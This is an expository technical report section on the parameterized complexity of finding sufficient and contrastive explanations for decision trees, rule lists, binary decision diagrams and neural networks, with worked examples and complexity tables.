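A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates without loops. Its input gates hold the features, its AND, OR and NOT gates combine their values, and one gate gives the output. Ordyniak and colleagues also allow *majority gates*, each with its own threshold t, which output 1 if at least t of their incoming values are 1.

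The decision list that has served as the running example also has a form as a tree with three tests:

- If y = 0, test z. The class is 1 if z = 0 and 0 if z = 1.
- If y = 1, test x. The class is 1 if x = 0 and 0 if x = 1.

The tree has two leaves of each class. A circuit that recognises class 0 needs one AND gate for each class 0 leaf:

- Gate p outputs 1 if y = 0 and z = 1. It takes its values from z and from a NOT gate attached to y.
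- Gate q outputs 1 if y = 1 and x = 1.
- The output gate o is an OR of p and q.

Any tree translates into a circuit in the same way. We build the circuit for the rarer class and, if we need the other class, add a NOT gate at the end.

Deleting p and q leaves only isolated gates and one connected pair, y and its NOT gate. In general, if the rarer class of a decision tree has L leaves, deleting L gates from its circuit leaves a forest, a graph without cycles. *Treewidth* measures how close a graph is to a forest. A forest has treewidth at most 1, and putting back a deleted vertex raises the treewidth by at most 1, however many edges the vertex has. The circuit therefore has treewidth at most L + 1.

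The theorem uses rank-width, which is small when we can repeatedly split a graph so that few patterns of edges cross each split. A graph with treewidth t has rank-width at most 3·2^(t−1), so the circuit has rank-width at most 3·2^L. This bound does not depend on the number of features, the depth of the tree or the number of leaves in the other class. For example, a credit model with a thousand leaves, only four of which lead to rejection, gives a circuit of rank-width at most 48.

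### One formula for every circuit

The next step is to express "S is a sufficient reason" as a property of the circuit. Ordyniak and colleagues call a set A of gates consistent if it contains exactly the gates that output 1 for some input. We can test this one gate at a time:

- An AND gate is in A exactly when all gates that feed into it are in A.
- An OR gate is in A exactly when at least one gate that feeds into it is in A.
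- A NOT gate is in A exactly when the gate that feeds into it is not in A.

Input gates can be in A or not, since any choice of them is an input. For e, where x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1, the gates that output 1 are z, the NOT gate of y, p and o. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for e exactly when the following formula holds:

There is a consistent set A that matches e, such that every consistent set B that agrees with A on S contains o if and only if A does.

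For S = {y, z}, B can come only from the inputs 001 and 101. Both switch on p and therefore o, so the formula holds. For S = {y}, B can also come from 000, which switches on only the NOT gate of y, so the formula fails.

The formula for contrastive explanations needs no "for every". It requires a consistent set for e and another for e with all features in S flipped, and exactly one of these sets must contain o. Flipping every feature in S is enough to find a smallest explanation, as in the search by explanation size.

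These formulas belong to *monadic second-order logic*, in which "there is" and "for every" can range over sets of gates as well as single gates. The formulas are the same for every tree because the three conditions apply to all gates at once. However, each majority gate needs its own condition with its own threshold, so the formula grows with the number of majority gates. The theorem therefore requires that number to be constant. A single tree, decision set or decision list needs no majority gates, and several trees that vote need one to count the votes.

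Finding the smallest set that satisfies a fixed formula of this kind is in FPT with rank-width as the parameter. For circuits without majority gates, this result goes back to Courcelle, Makowsky and Rotics in 2000. To include majority gates, Ordyniak and colleagues use an extension of the logic that can state that a set has at least t elements, together with a 2023 theorem by Bergougnoux, Dreier and Jaffke.

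The formula defines only what an explanation is, and the algorithm finds a small one. *ExplAIner* (2026) proves that no formula of FOIL, a weaker query language for classifiers based on first-order logic, defines the smallest sufficient reasons over decision trees. The paper therefore adds an explicit optimisation step to the language, and a program can then compute these reasons with polynomially many calls to a solver for NP problems.

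### Few leaves in the rarer class

The general theorem gives poor estimates of running times because the bound on rank-width is already exponential in L. A direct algorithm for sufficient reasons of a single tree treats the two classes differently and needs only about 2^L steps, times a polynomial.

If the input belongs to the class with more leaves, a smallest sufficient reason is a smallest hitting set for L sets, one for each leaf of the other class. A program can go through the features one by one and record, for each collection of sets hit so far, the fewest features that hit them. This record has 2^L entries, so the program takes about a billion steps when L = 20 and there are 1,000 features.

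If the input belongs to the rarer class, the algorithm goes through the sets of leaves that could remain reachable once the explanation fixes its features. All these leaves must be in the rarer class, and one of them must be the input's own leaf, which leaves at most 2^(L−1) sets. For each set R, it does the following:

1. Keep only the branches of the tree that lead to leaves in R.
2. Wherever a test has lost one of its two branches, add the feature it tests to the explanation.
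3. Reject R if the input's value for such a feature leads into the lost branch.

If the algorithm does not reject R, the features it has collected are a sufficient reason, because every input that agrees on them ends in a leaf of R. The smallest such reason over all sets R is a minimum sufficient reason. In the running example, the tree puts the input 111 in class 0 after testing y and x. If R contains only the leaf that 111 reaches, the result is {x, y}. If R contains both class 0 leaves, the algorithm keeps both branches of the test of y, and the result is {x, z}. This is a sufficient reason because x = 1 and z = 1 force class 0 for either value of y, even though the tree does not test z when it classifies 111.

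This algorithm works well on trees with many classes. To explain why a tree recognised a particular digit, we can merge the other nine digits into one class. Simas's tree has 121 leaves, about 12 per digit, and for a digit with 12 leaves we need to try at most 2,048 sets R.

Trees that compute the same classification can have different values of the parameter. Audemard and colleagues give an example with four features in which the class is 1 when x₄ = 1 and either x₁ = 1 or x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Their tree tests x₁ first and has 12 leaves, five of them in class 1. A tree that tests x₄ first needs only five leaves, two of them in class 1. Both trees have the same explanations, so simplifying a tree before explaining its decisions can help.

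Trees learned from data are usually too large for this method. On the 12 datasets that Audemard and colleagues report in detail, the average number of leaves ranges from about 250 to 6,900, so a running time of 2^L is impractical unless one class is very rare. They gave the hitting-set problem to a constraint solver. On 87 of their 90 datasets, it listed all the smallest sufficient reasons for every input they tried. On the other three, it reached their limit of 10,000 reasons for a few inputs. The median time exceeded one second on only two datasets.

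Small L therefore cannot explain why these trees are easy. Part of the reason is that most leaves are redundant for any one input, because the set of features that blocks one leaf often contains the set that blocks another. In the tree of about 6,900 leaves that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, a typical decision had only 54 subset-minimal contrastive explanations. For the COMPAS dataset, also about reoffending, the median was 13 in a tree of about 600 leaves, so the table of hit sets has only 2^13 = 8,192 entries. For the largest median, 201, the table would need 2^201 entries, which is infeasible, so the solver's speed there must have some other cause.

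### Why rule sets are harder than trees

In a decision tree with two classes, each path from the root to a leaf is a rule for the leaf's class, and no two of these rules apply to the same input. To check a sufficient reason, we test whether its fixed features contradict every rule for the opposite class.

A decision set has rules for only one class. This makes explanations for the default class easy to check, since an explanation only has to contradict every rule. A smallest contrastive explanation for an input in that class is also easy to find. It consists of the conditions that the input fails in the rule where it fails the fewest.

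The difficulty arises when the input satisfies a rule. Another input reaches the default class only if it escapes all the rules at once, and nowhere does the model list the inputs that do. Consider these four rules, whose first three appeared earlier:

- if p = 0 then 1;
- if p = 1 and q = 0 then 1;
- if q = 1 and r = 0 then 1;
- if p = 1 and r = 1 then 1.

With the fourth rule, every input is in class 1, but we can't see this from any single rule. We can confirm it by counting the inputs each rule covers, which are 4, 2, 2 and 2, a total of 10. Two inputs, 010 and 101, satisfy two rules each, so the rules cover 10 − 2 = 8 different inputs, which is all 8 inputs. The leaves of a tree don't overlap, so their counts can be added without subtracting anything.

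With m rules, this method may have to consider every combination of rules, up to 2^m terms. Rewriting the decision set as a tree does not avoid this, since the tree can need exponentially many leaves.

Rule sets look readable because a person can follow a single decision by finding a rule that applies and reading its class. In a decision set, the features in that rule form a sufficient reason, though it may be much larger than the smallest one, which in the example is the empty set. In a decision list, the features in the rule need not form a sufficient reason. The list in the running example assigns 100 to class 1 through its default rule, which has no conditions, but the empty set is not a sufficient reason because the list assigns other inputs to class 0.

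### Few rules

The counting method is practical when there are few rules. With 20 rules, one check requires about a million terms, so with 100 features, deletion finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason in about 100 million steps. The method also works for decision lists if, for each rule of the opposite class, we count the inputs that satisfy that rule and no earlier one.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also in FPT with the number of rules as the parameter. Ordyniak and colleagues prove this by translating decision lists into circuits. Each rule becomes an AND gate, and neighbouring rules of the same class share an OR gate. A group of rules decides the class only if it applies and no earlier group of the opposite class does. For class 0 in the running example, the circuit is

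(x AND y) OR ((NOT y AND z) AND NOT (NOT x AND NOT z)).

The circuit for a list of m rules has at most 3m gates besides the features, their NOT gates and the output gate. Deleting these extra gates leaves a forest, so the circuit's rank-width is at most 3·2^(3m).

There is also a more direct way to see why the number of features stops mattering. Relative to the input, each rule requires a feature to have its current value, requires the opposite value or does not mention it. With m rules, this gives at most 3^m types of feature. Within a type, the features are interchangeable, and only three choices make a difference:

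- If we fix none of them, another input can satisfy the rules that need their current values, or those that need the opposite values.
- If we fix one, no input that agrees with it can satisfy the rules that need the opposite values, but the other features can still break the rules that need the current ones.
- If we fix all of them, the current values are certain.

Fixing two of five features of the same type thus achieves no more than fixing one. So there are at most 3^(3^m) candidate explanations, regardless of the number of features.

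This proves that the problem is in FPT, but the bound is enormous. With three rules, there can be 26 types of features that some rule mentions, and thus up to 2.5 trillion candidates. In a small model, most types will not occur, so the bound is a poor estimate of the actual work. Smallest sufficient reasons are much easier to find when a decision set predicts its default class, because they are then smallest hitting sets for m sets, which take about n·2^m steps to find for n features.

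Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026) proved in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* that the same structural parameters also work for explanations that only have to hold with a stated probability.

### Short rules

Designers often keep rules short so that people can read them. Finding sufficient reasons is still hard when rules are short, because the hardness proof for constant models works with three conditions per rule and k = 0.

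If each rule in a list has at most two conditions, checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason takes polynomial time. An input that agrees with the fixed features and reaches a given rule must violate at least one condition of every earlier rule. Deciding whether such an input exists is a 2-SAT problem, which can be solved in linear time. Deleting features one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient, therefore finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, because the hitting set problem for sets of two elements is vertex cover.

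For contrastive explanations, short rules do help if k is small too. The algorithm of Ordyniak and colleagues looks for a small change that makes a particular rule of the opposite class decide:

1. Choose a rule of the opposite class, and flip every feature that violates its conditions.
2. If no earlier rule applies to the changed input, the chosen rule now decides, and the flipped features are a contrastive explanation.
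3. Otherwise, take an earlier rule that applies. Try flipping each of its features in turn, except those already flipped and those in the chosen rule, and return to step 2.
4. Give up on a branch when it has flipped more than k features or has none left to try.

The algorithm does this for every rule of the opposite class and returns the smallest set it finds.

In the running example, e is in class 0, so the chosen rule can be the one for x = 0 and z = 0 or the default. For the first, the algorithm flips z, which gives 000. The only earlier rule applies only if x = 1 and y = 1, so it does not apply to 000, and {z} is a contrastive explanation. For the default, the algorithm starts with no flips, and the rule for y = 0 and z = 1 applies. Flipping y gives 011, which reaches the default, so {y} is another explanation. Flipping z instead gives 000, to which the rule for x = 0 and z = 0 applies.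 The algorithm must then also flip x, and it ends with the larger set {x, z}.

If each rule has at most *a* conditions, the search has at most *a* options at each step and takes at most *k* steps. The running time is proportional to *a*^*k* times the square of the model's size. With at most four conditions per rule and *k* = 5, the search has at most 1,024 branches for each rule, or about 100,000 for a list of 100 rules. For the same *k* and 1,000 features, the flip search would need 8.3 trillion runs of the model.

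Both limits are necessary. The problem is W[2]-hard in k when rules can be long. With three conditions per rule and no limit on k, deciding whether any contrastive explanation exists is NP-hard.

### Binary decision diagrams

Decision trees can be large partly because they repeat the same tests in different branches. A *binary decision diagram* is like a decision tree, except that different branches can lead to the same test and there are only two end points, one for each class. It is *ordered* if every path tests the features in the same order. Its *width* is the largest number of tests it contains for any one feature. Such diagrams can represent the decisions of naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature separately.

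An ordered decision diagram can be much smaller than an equivalent decision tree. To decide whether an odd number of 20 features are 1, a tree needs 1,048,576 leaves, half of them in each class. An ordered diagram needs at most two nodes per feature, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count, so it has width 2 and 39 tests.

Ordyniak and colleagues announced a second part of their paper on these diagrams, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The 2024 version already contains the main results for ordered diagrams. They match the results for a single tree, with width replacing the number of leaves in the rarer class as the parameter. For a single ordered diagram, subset-minimal explanations and smallest contrastive explanations can be found in polynomial time. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, and W[2]-hard when parameterized by k, but in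 FPT when parameterized by the width. The doctoral thesis of co-author Rychlicki (2026), *Parameterized complexity in graph theory, logic and machine learning*, covers several further kinds of diagram and lists explanation size and model width among the parameters of its FPT algorithms.

The polynomial algorithms work because a diagram, like a tree, has explicit paths to both classes. To check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, we delete the arrows that contradict their fixed values and test whether the opposite end point is still reachable. To find a smallest contrastive explanation, we give each arrow length 0 if it agrees with the input and 1 if it does not. A shortest path to the opposite end point then gives a smallest set of features to change.

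The FPT result uses the circuit theorem again. Each test becomes an OR gate, which outputs 1 if the test leads to the right class, and each arrow becomes an AND gate that combines a feature's value with the result of the next test. Gates for one feature connect only to gates for the next, so the circuit is a long strip whose thickness depends on the diagram's width and not on the number of features.

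Models with a fixed order of tests can therefore be very compact, but a fixed order alone does not make trees any easier to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues showed in 2025 that every hardness result for decision trees also holds for trees that test their features in the same order on every path. For example, every path in the tree that encoded dominating sets already tested a, b, c and d in that order.

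## Depth, width and weights of neural networks

An algorithm can explain a decision tree or rule list by going through its leaves or rules. A neural network has no such list, but we can measure its *depth* (the number of layers), its *width* (the number of neurons in a layer) and the size of its weights. The explanation problems remain hard when only one of these is small. But if the first hidden layer has few neurons and its weights are small whole numbers, we can find smallest contrastive explanations in polynomial time, however deep the rest of the network is.

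As in the work of Barceló and colleagues, the output neuron counts as a layer, so a network with one hidden layer has two layers.

### One hidden layer is enough for hardness

An MLP can simulate any Boolean circuit. NOT and AND take one neuron each, as in the earlier hardness proofs, and OR can be built from them because "a or b" equals "not (not a and not b)". If a value has to skip a layer, a neuron with weight 1 passes it on unchanged. The circuits in these proofs take only a few layers to simulate, so all the hardness results that Barceló and colleagues prove for MLPs hold at a small, fixed depth.

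One hidden layer is enough for the smallest contrastive explanation. Each of the sets {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {c, d} from the dominating-set example gets a hidden neuron that outputs 1 if all the set's features are 0. The neuron for {a, b} computes max(0, 1 − a − b). The output neuron gives each hidden neuron weight −1 and has no constant, so the class is 1 only if every hidden neuron outputs 0.

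On the input 0000, the total is −4 and the class is 0. Flipping a alone raises the total to −2, because {b, c, d} and {c, d} still contain no 1. Flipping b and c raises it to 0 and reverses the decision. The smallest contrastive explanation is therefore a smallest hitting set, so finding one with at most k features is W[2]-hard in k for networks with one hidden layer and only the weights 0 and −1.

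Checking sufficient reasons is hard at the same depth. We can turn a decision set into a network with one hidden neuron per rule. A rule with the conditions p = 1 and q = 0 becomes the neuron max(0, p − q), and the output neuron outputs 1 if at least one hidden neuron does. Deciding whether a decision set is constant is coNP-hard with three conditions per rule, so for these networks it is coNP-hard to check even whether the empty set is a sufficient reason.

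These proofs use binary features, but real-valued features are no easier. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) encodes a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses in a network with two hidden layers and 4n + 2m + 1 non-input neurons. On a binary input, the network outputs the number of clauses it satisfies. On any other input, the output is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. For 20 variables and 91 clauses, the network has 263 non-input neurons, and some input makes it output 91 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

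### Depth when the number of changes is small

Since the problem is already hard for two layers, ordinary complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore compared how hard it is, at different depths, to find a contrastive explanation that changes at most k features, with k as the parameter. They limited the weights to *logarithmic length*, meaning that every weight and bias in a network with N neurons has at most O(log N) decimal digits. The weights are therefore at most polynomially large in N.

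The W(Maj) hierarchy measures the difficulty of parameterized problems using circuits made only of *majority gates*. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and it may read the same input several times. A gate is large if it has more than a fixed number of inputs, and the *weft* of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. The class W(Maj)[t] contains every parameterized problem that reduces to deciding whether a majority circuit with weft at most t and constant depth outputs 1 on some input with exactly k ones. Replacing the majority gates with AND, OR and NOT gates gives the usual class W[t]. Michael Fellows and colleagues introduced the majority version and proved that W(Maj)[1] equals W[1].

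Barceló and colleagues proved that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, finding a contrastive explanation with at most k features is W(Maj)[t]-hard and lies in W(Maj)[3t + 7].

The hardness proof turns a majority circuit into a network:

1. Flatten the circuit. A path through a circuit of weft t passes at most t large gates and at most t + 1 groups of small gates. Each group has a bounded number of inputs, so an OR of ANDs can replace it, and majority gates can compute both. This gives t + 2(t + 1) levels, plus a final gate, for a total of 3t + 3.
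2. Replace every majority gate, except the output gate, with two neurons. With five inputs, of which s are 1, the difference max(0, s − 2) − max(0, s − 3) is 0 for s up to 2 and 1 from 3 upwards.
3. Add one more input that must be 1 for the network to output 1. The all-zero input is then in class 0, and reversing the decision means finding k ones that satisfy the circuit, plus the extra one.

The other half of the theorem converts a network into a majority circuit, and the limit on weights matters for this conversion. A ReLU neuron outputs a number but a gate outputs a single bit, so Barceló and colleagues replace each neuron with many neurons that output 0 or 1. If the weights are whole numbers and no value in the network exceeds S, then max(0, y) is the number of thresholds among 1, 2, …, S that y reaches. For y = 2 and S = 3, the neurons for thresholds 1, 2 and 3 output 1, 1 and 0, which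 add up to 2.

The bound on S is a power whose exponent is the number of layers. For six layers of at most 100 neurons, with whole-number weights up to 10, the bound is (101 × 10)^6, or about 10^18. When the depth is fixed, the bound is polynomial in the size of the network, but it is far too large for an actual program. If the weights are not limited, it may not be polynomial. Four more layers mark the features that change and turn weighted votes into majorities, which brings the total to 3t + 7.

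The theorem shows that the problem for six layers is in W(Maj)[10] (t = 1) and that the problem for 36 layers is W(Maj)[11]-hard (t = 11). The problem for 36 layers is therefore harder than the one for six if W(Maj)[10] is strictly smaller than W(Maj)[11]. In general, the problem is harder for 9t + 27 layers than for 3t + 3 layers if every level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below.

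That assumption is unproven. Proving it would show that P ≠ NP, because all the levels would equal FPT if P = NP. The assumption is stronger than FPT ≠ W[1], which would still allow two higher levels to be equal.

Barceló and colleagues describe the result as theoretical evidence that shallow networks are more interpretable. This evidence is weak for two reasons. The theorem doesn't separate six layers from 35, because the lower bound rises by one level for every three layers and must pass level 10 to show a difference. Shallow networks are also unlikely to have an FPT algorithm, since the hitting-set network above has only two layers and is W[2]-hard to explain. For both shallow and deep networks, the theorem gives no faster algorithm than the flip search, which tries all sets of at most k features and takes about n^k runs of the model.

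### A narrow first layer with large weights

If the weights can be large, networks with few hidden neurons are not easier to explain, even when they have only two. This needs a separate argument because every hidden neuron above stood for a set or a rule.

Suppose a network has four binary features with weights 3, 5, 6 and 9, and let s be the total weight of the features that are 1. One hidden neuron computes max(0, s − 14) and the other computes max(0, 14 − s). The output neuron subtracts both, so the class is 1 only if both are 0, meaning s is exactly 14. The input 0000 is in class 0. Changing its class requires setting features to 1 whose weights add up to 14, such as those with weights 5 and 9.

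In general, this is the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete. Deciding whether a contrastive explanation exists for such a network is therefore NP-hard, and checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason is coNP-hard. The network has one hidden layer with two neurons, which act like two linear models that must both agree. With a second hidden layer, one neuron in the first layer is enough for these hardness results, because it can pass s to these two.

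Large weights make this possible because they let one neuron store the whole input. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the weighted sum is the input read as a binary number, so each input gives a different sum. For 100 features, the largest weight is 2^99, which has 30 digits. The rest of the network can extract the binary digits one by one, like the network with one real input that Grohe and colleagues used to encode a formula.

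### Counting the reachable totals

If the first hidden layer is narrow and its weights are small, many inputs produce the same weighted sums at its neurons. The network's output depends on the input only through these sums, so an algorithm can keep track of them instead of the inputs. If the layer has w neurons with integer weights between −W and W, and the input has n binary features, each neuron's sum takes at most nW + 1 values, so there are at most (nW + 1)^w combinations of sums.

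A dynamic program finds the smallest contrastive explanation for an input x as follows:

1. Start a table with one entry, in which each neuron's total is its bias and the cost is 0.
2. Go through the features. From every entry, make two new ones. In one of them, the feature keeps its value in x and the cost stays the same. In the other, it has the opposite value and the cost rises by 1. If two entries have the same totals, keep the cheaper one.
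3. After the last feature, run the rest of the network on each entry's totals. The lowest cost among the entries with the other class is the size of a smallest contrastive explanation.

In the example with weights 3, 5, 6 and 9, it is enough to track s, because both neurons depend only on it. Starting from 0000, the table grows like this:

| After the feature with weight | Reachable totals (cost in brackets) |
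|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (0), 3 (1) |
| 5 | 0 (0), 3 (1), 5 (1), 8 (2) |
| 6 | 0 (0), 3 (1), 5 (1), 6 (1), 8 (2), 9 (2), 11 (2), 14 (3) |
| 9 | 0 (0), 3 (1), 5 (1), 6 (1), 8 (2), 9 (1), 11 (2), 12 (2), 14 (2), 15 (2), 17 (3), 18 (3), 20 (3), 23 (4) |

The total 14 first appears with cost 3, from the features with weights 3, 5 and 6. The last feature, with weight 9, lowers the cost to 2, because 5 and 9 also add up to 14. The 16 inputs produce only 14 distinct totals. Tracking totals instead of inputs saves little with four features, but the number of inputs doubles with each new feature, while the number of possible totals grows only in proportion to nW.

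The same table can be used to check whether a set S is a sufficient reason. The program keeps the features in S at their values in x, lets the others take both values and ignores the costs. S is a sufficient reason if all final entries have the class of x. For example, if we fix only the feature with weight 5 at 0, the reachable totals are 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. None of them is 14, so this feature alone is a sufficient reason for the class of 0000. The deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason with n such checks.

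For 100 features, the table can have at most this many entries:

| Neurons in the first hidden layer | Weights up to 1 | Weights up to 3 | Weights up to 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 301 | 12,701 |
| 2 | 10,201 | 90,601 | 1.6 × 10^8 |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 2.7 × 10^7 | 2.0 × 10^12 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^20 |

With two neurons and weights up to 3, the program makes at most 100 × 2 × 90,601 updates (about 18 million), which takes seconds. With five neurons, the program is impractical. The last column is for weights stored as 8-bit integers, a common format for compressed networks.

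### Why the exponent grows with the width

The running time is polynomial for each fixed w, but the exponent is w, so this is an XP algorithm, not an FPT one. We cannot expect much better, even if every first-layer weight is 0 or 1, because a neuron that adds up eight features can output any whole number from 0 to 8, which is enough to identify a vertex of a small graph.

Froese and colleagues built a network of 27 hidden neurons that takes three numbers and reaches its maximum when they are the labels of three mutually adjacent vertices in the example graph with vertices 1, 2, 4 and 8. We can add a first hidden layer of three neurons, each summing its own eight binary features. The resulting network has 24 features and outputs 1 on some input exactly when the graph has a clique of size three. In general, a first hidden layer of w neurons is enough to encode a clique of size w, so an algorithm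 that is FPT in w would put the clique problem in FPT.

That construction needs a large second layer. Finding a smallest contrastive explanation is in FPT when parameterized by the total number h of hidden neurons and the largest first-layer weight W. Features with the same current value and the same first-layer weights are interchangeable, and there are at most 2(2W + 1)^w types of feature. Once we choose which hidden neurons are active, the output is a linear function of the features. Finding the fewest flips is then an integer program whose variables are the numbers of features to flip of each type. Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programming is in FPT when parameterized by the number of variables. For example, two hidden neurons with first-layer weights −1, 0 and 1 give at most 18 types and four choices of active neurons.

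Finding a smallest sufficient reason takes more computation than finding a subset-minimal one. We can check every choice of how many features of each type to fix, which takes polynomial time when w and W are constants. For two neurons with weights −1, 0 and 1, there are 16 types that affect the network, so 100 features spread evenly over these types give about 5.7 × 10^13 choices. This number grows polynomially with the number of features, but the exponent is 16, so subset-minimal explanations are the practical option.

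The table below collects the results for binary features. In each row, the listed quantities stay small and everything else can grow.

| What stays small | Smallest contrastive explanation | Checking a sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and weights | para-NP-hard | para-coNP-hard |
| Layers, weights and explanation size k | in XP, W[2]-hard | para-coNP-hard |
| Neurons in the hidden layers | para-NP-hard | para-coNP-hard |
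| Neurons in the first hidden layer, and its weights | in XP, not in FPT unless FPT = W[1] | in XP, not in FPT unless FPT = W[1] |
| Neurons in all hidden layers, and first-layer weights | FPT | FPT |

Only the first hidden layer has to be narrow for the dynamic program to work. A narrow later layer does not help if the first is wide, as in the hitting-set network, which has one hidden neuron per set, all feeding a single output neuron.

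### Published versions of the method

Counting reachable totals is standard for linear models, but the closest published algorithms for networks solve other problems. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) translates a single neuron into an ordered decision diagram, in polynomial time if the number of digits in the weights is fixed. The test case was a neuron that tells two handwritten digits apart in images of 16 × 16 pixels, so it has n = 256 inputs. An earlier exact method can take about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^128 here. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits in the weights.

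Each entry in the dynamic program's table corresponds to a test in an ordered diagram of the kind discussed in the previous section, and the lowest cost can be found with the shortest-path method for such diagrams. With several neurons, each test has to record all their totals, so the diagram's width can be as large as (nW + 1)^w.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study width for a different kind of explanation. SHAP values divide a model's output among its features by averaging how much each feature adds to every possible set of other features. Computing them for *binarized* networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or 1, is para-NP-hard with depth as the parameter, because the problem is already hard with one hidden layer. With width as the parameter, the problem is in XP.

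Computing SHAP values for binarized neural networks is in FPT when the largest neuron threshold R is a parameter alongside the width w. A neuron's threshold is the minimum number of its inputs that must be 1 for it to output 1, after we write each input as 0 or 1 and negate those with weight −1. The algorithm converts the network into a chain of small tables, one per feature, in time R^w, up to a polynomial factor.

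The same trick improves the dynamic program for contrastive explanations, because a count can stop as soon as it reaches R. For 1,000 features, three such neurons and R = 10, the table has at most 11^3 = 1,331 entries instead of about a billion, and the program makes about 2.7 million updates. For these networks, finding a smallest contrastive explanation and checking a sufficient reason are therefore in FPT, with w and R as the parameters. Training can also keep R small, and according to Marzouk and colleagues, Jia and Rinard found that this makes networks easier to verify.

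Computing SHAP values is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs and unrestricted weights. For a perceptron, however, sorting the weights gives a smallest sufficient reason and a smallest contrastive explanation, so results for SHAP do not automatically carry over to the explanations in this report.

Rounding is another way to get small weights, but an explanation that is correct for the rounded network may be wrong for the original. We might therefore ask for a sufficient reason that holds for every network whose weights lie within the rounding error. Wurm's results suggest that this is much harder. He proved that verification becomes complete for ∃ℝ when the weights may vary within given ranges, even if the ranges are very narrow and the neurons have no activation function. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial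 equations and inequalities has a real solution, and it includes all of NP. When the weights are fixed, verifying a network of such neurons takes polynomial time. When they vary, the problem contains products of unknowns, because a weight in one layer multiplies a value that depends on weights in earlier layers.

### Parameters of a network and of its parts

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, combine depth, weights and other quantities systematically. They mainly study explanations that consist of neurons instead of input features. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer a network often look for a *subnetwork*, a small set of neurons that produces the network's behaviour without the others. The paper gives the following results for an MLP and one input:

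| Problem | Complexity | Still hard when all of these stay small |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest subnetwork that gives the same output | NP-complete | W[1]-hard: layers, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, and every measure of the subnetwork's size |
| Fewest neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | W[1]-hard: layers, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, number of neurons removed |
| Fewest neurons to set to a given value so that the output changes | NP-complete | W[1]-hard: layers, outputs, weights, biases, number of neurons set |
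| Fewest neurons to overwrite with values from another input so that the output matches that input's | NP-complete | W[2]-hard: layers, outputs, weights, biases, number of neurons overwritten |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | W[1]-hard: layers, outputs, weights, biases, explanation size k |

The last column does not include the network's width. If depth and width are both small, the network has few neurons, and we can try every subnetwork. Adolfi and colleagues count the input layer in the width, so a small width also means few features, and we can find sufficient reasons by exhaustive search. In the dynamic program, by contrast, the first hidden layer is narrow but the number of features can be large.

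Their proof for sufficient reasons needs only one hidden layer. For example, a graph with vertices u, v, w and x and every edge except the one between u and v gives a network with one input feature per vertex and one hidden neuron per edge. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if both ends of its edge are 1, and the output neuron outputs 1 if at least three hidden neurons do. The input to explain is 1111. Fixing u, w and x is a sufficient reason, because the three edges between them stay active even if v is 0. Fixing u, v and w is not, because only two edges stay active if x is 0. So three features are a sufficient reason only if their vertices form a clique.

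The decision-set network above gives a stronger hardness result for the same parameters, because explaining it is coNP-hard even when they are all constant. The clique network shows that choosing the right features is hard for neural networks even when checking a choice is easy. None of its weights on features is negative, so setting features to 0 can never activate an edge, and we can check a set by running the network once with all other features at 0.

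For subnetworks, the proof also starts from clique, but the network has a single input. The input neuron feeds one neuron per vertex, these feed one neuron per edge, and the output neuron again needs three active edges. The example graph gives 1 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 11 neurons. A subnetwork with eight neurons can give the same output only if it keeps the input, the output, three vertices and the three edges between them. So finding a small subnetwork stays hard even with one feature, whereas sufficient reasons are easy to find when there are few features and they are binary.

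Removing neurons one at a time does not reliably give a subset-minimal subnetwork either. The deletion algorithm works for sufficient reasons because adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, but adding neurons to a subnetwork that gives the right output can change that output. Suppose two hidden neurons both output 1, and the output neuron subtracts the second from the first and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0. If the algorithm tries the first neuron first, it keeps it, because removing it changes the output. It then removes the second, which makes the first unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues list finding a subset-minimal subnetwork, with no limit on its size, as an open problem.

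They propose a weaker goal, a *quasi-minimal* subnetwork, with at least one known neuron whose removal changes the output. We can find one in polynomial time by removing neurons in any order until the output changes, then putting the last one back. They argue that a popular method for finding subnetworks, which removes a component whenever this has little effect on the behaviour, is well suited to this goal. Such a method runs in polynomial time, so we should not expect it to solve the hard problems in the table.

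Finding the smallest subnetwork that matches the full network on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A subnetwork that matches it only on the tested inputs can fail on others, just as an anchor can fail on inputs outside its table.

### Why the rank-width theorem does not reach networks

The theorem about Boolean circuits gave FPT algorithms for trees, rule lists and decision diagrams. It does not give them for neural networks, because Ordyniak and colleagues allow only a constant number of majority gates. Each of these gates adds a condition to the formula that defines an explanation, and the running time depends on the length of that formula.

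An ensemble of trees has a single majority gate that counts votes, but every neuron in a network does this kind of counting, so a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would need 10,000 such conditions. ReLU neurons are harder to handle because they output a number instead of a yes or no. Replacing a ReLU neuron with threshold neurons, as in the proof about depth, can take as many threshold neurons as the ReLU neuron's largest value, which can grow with the number of features.

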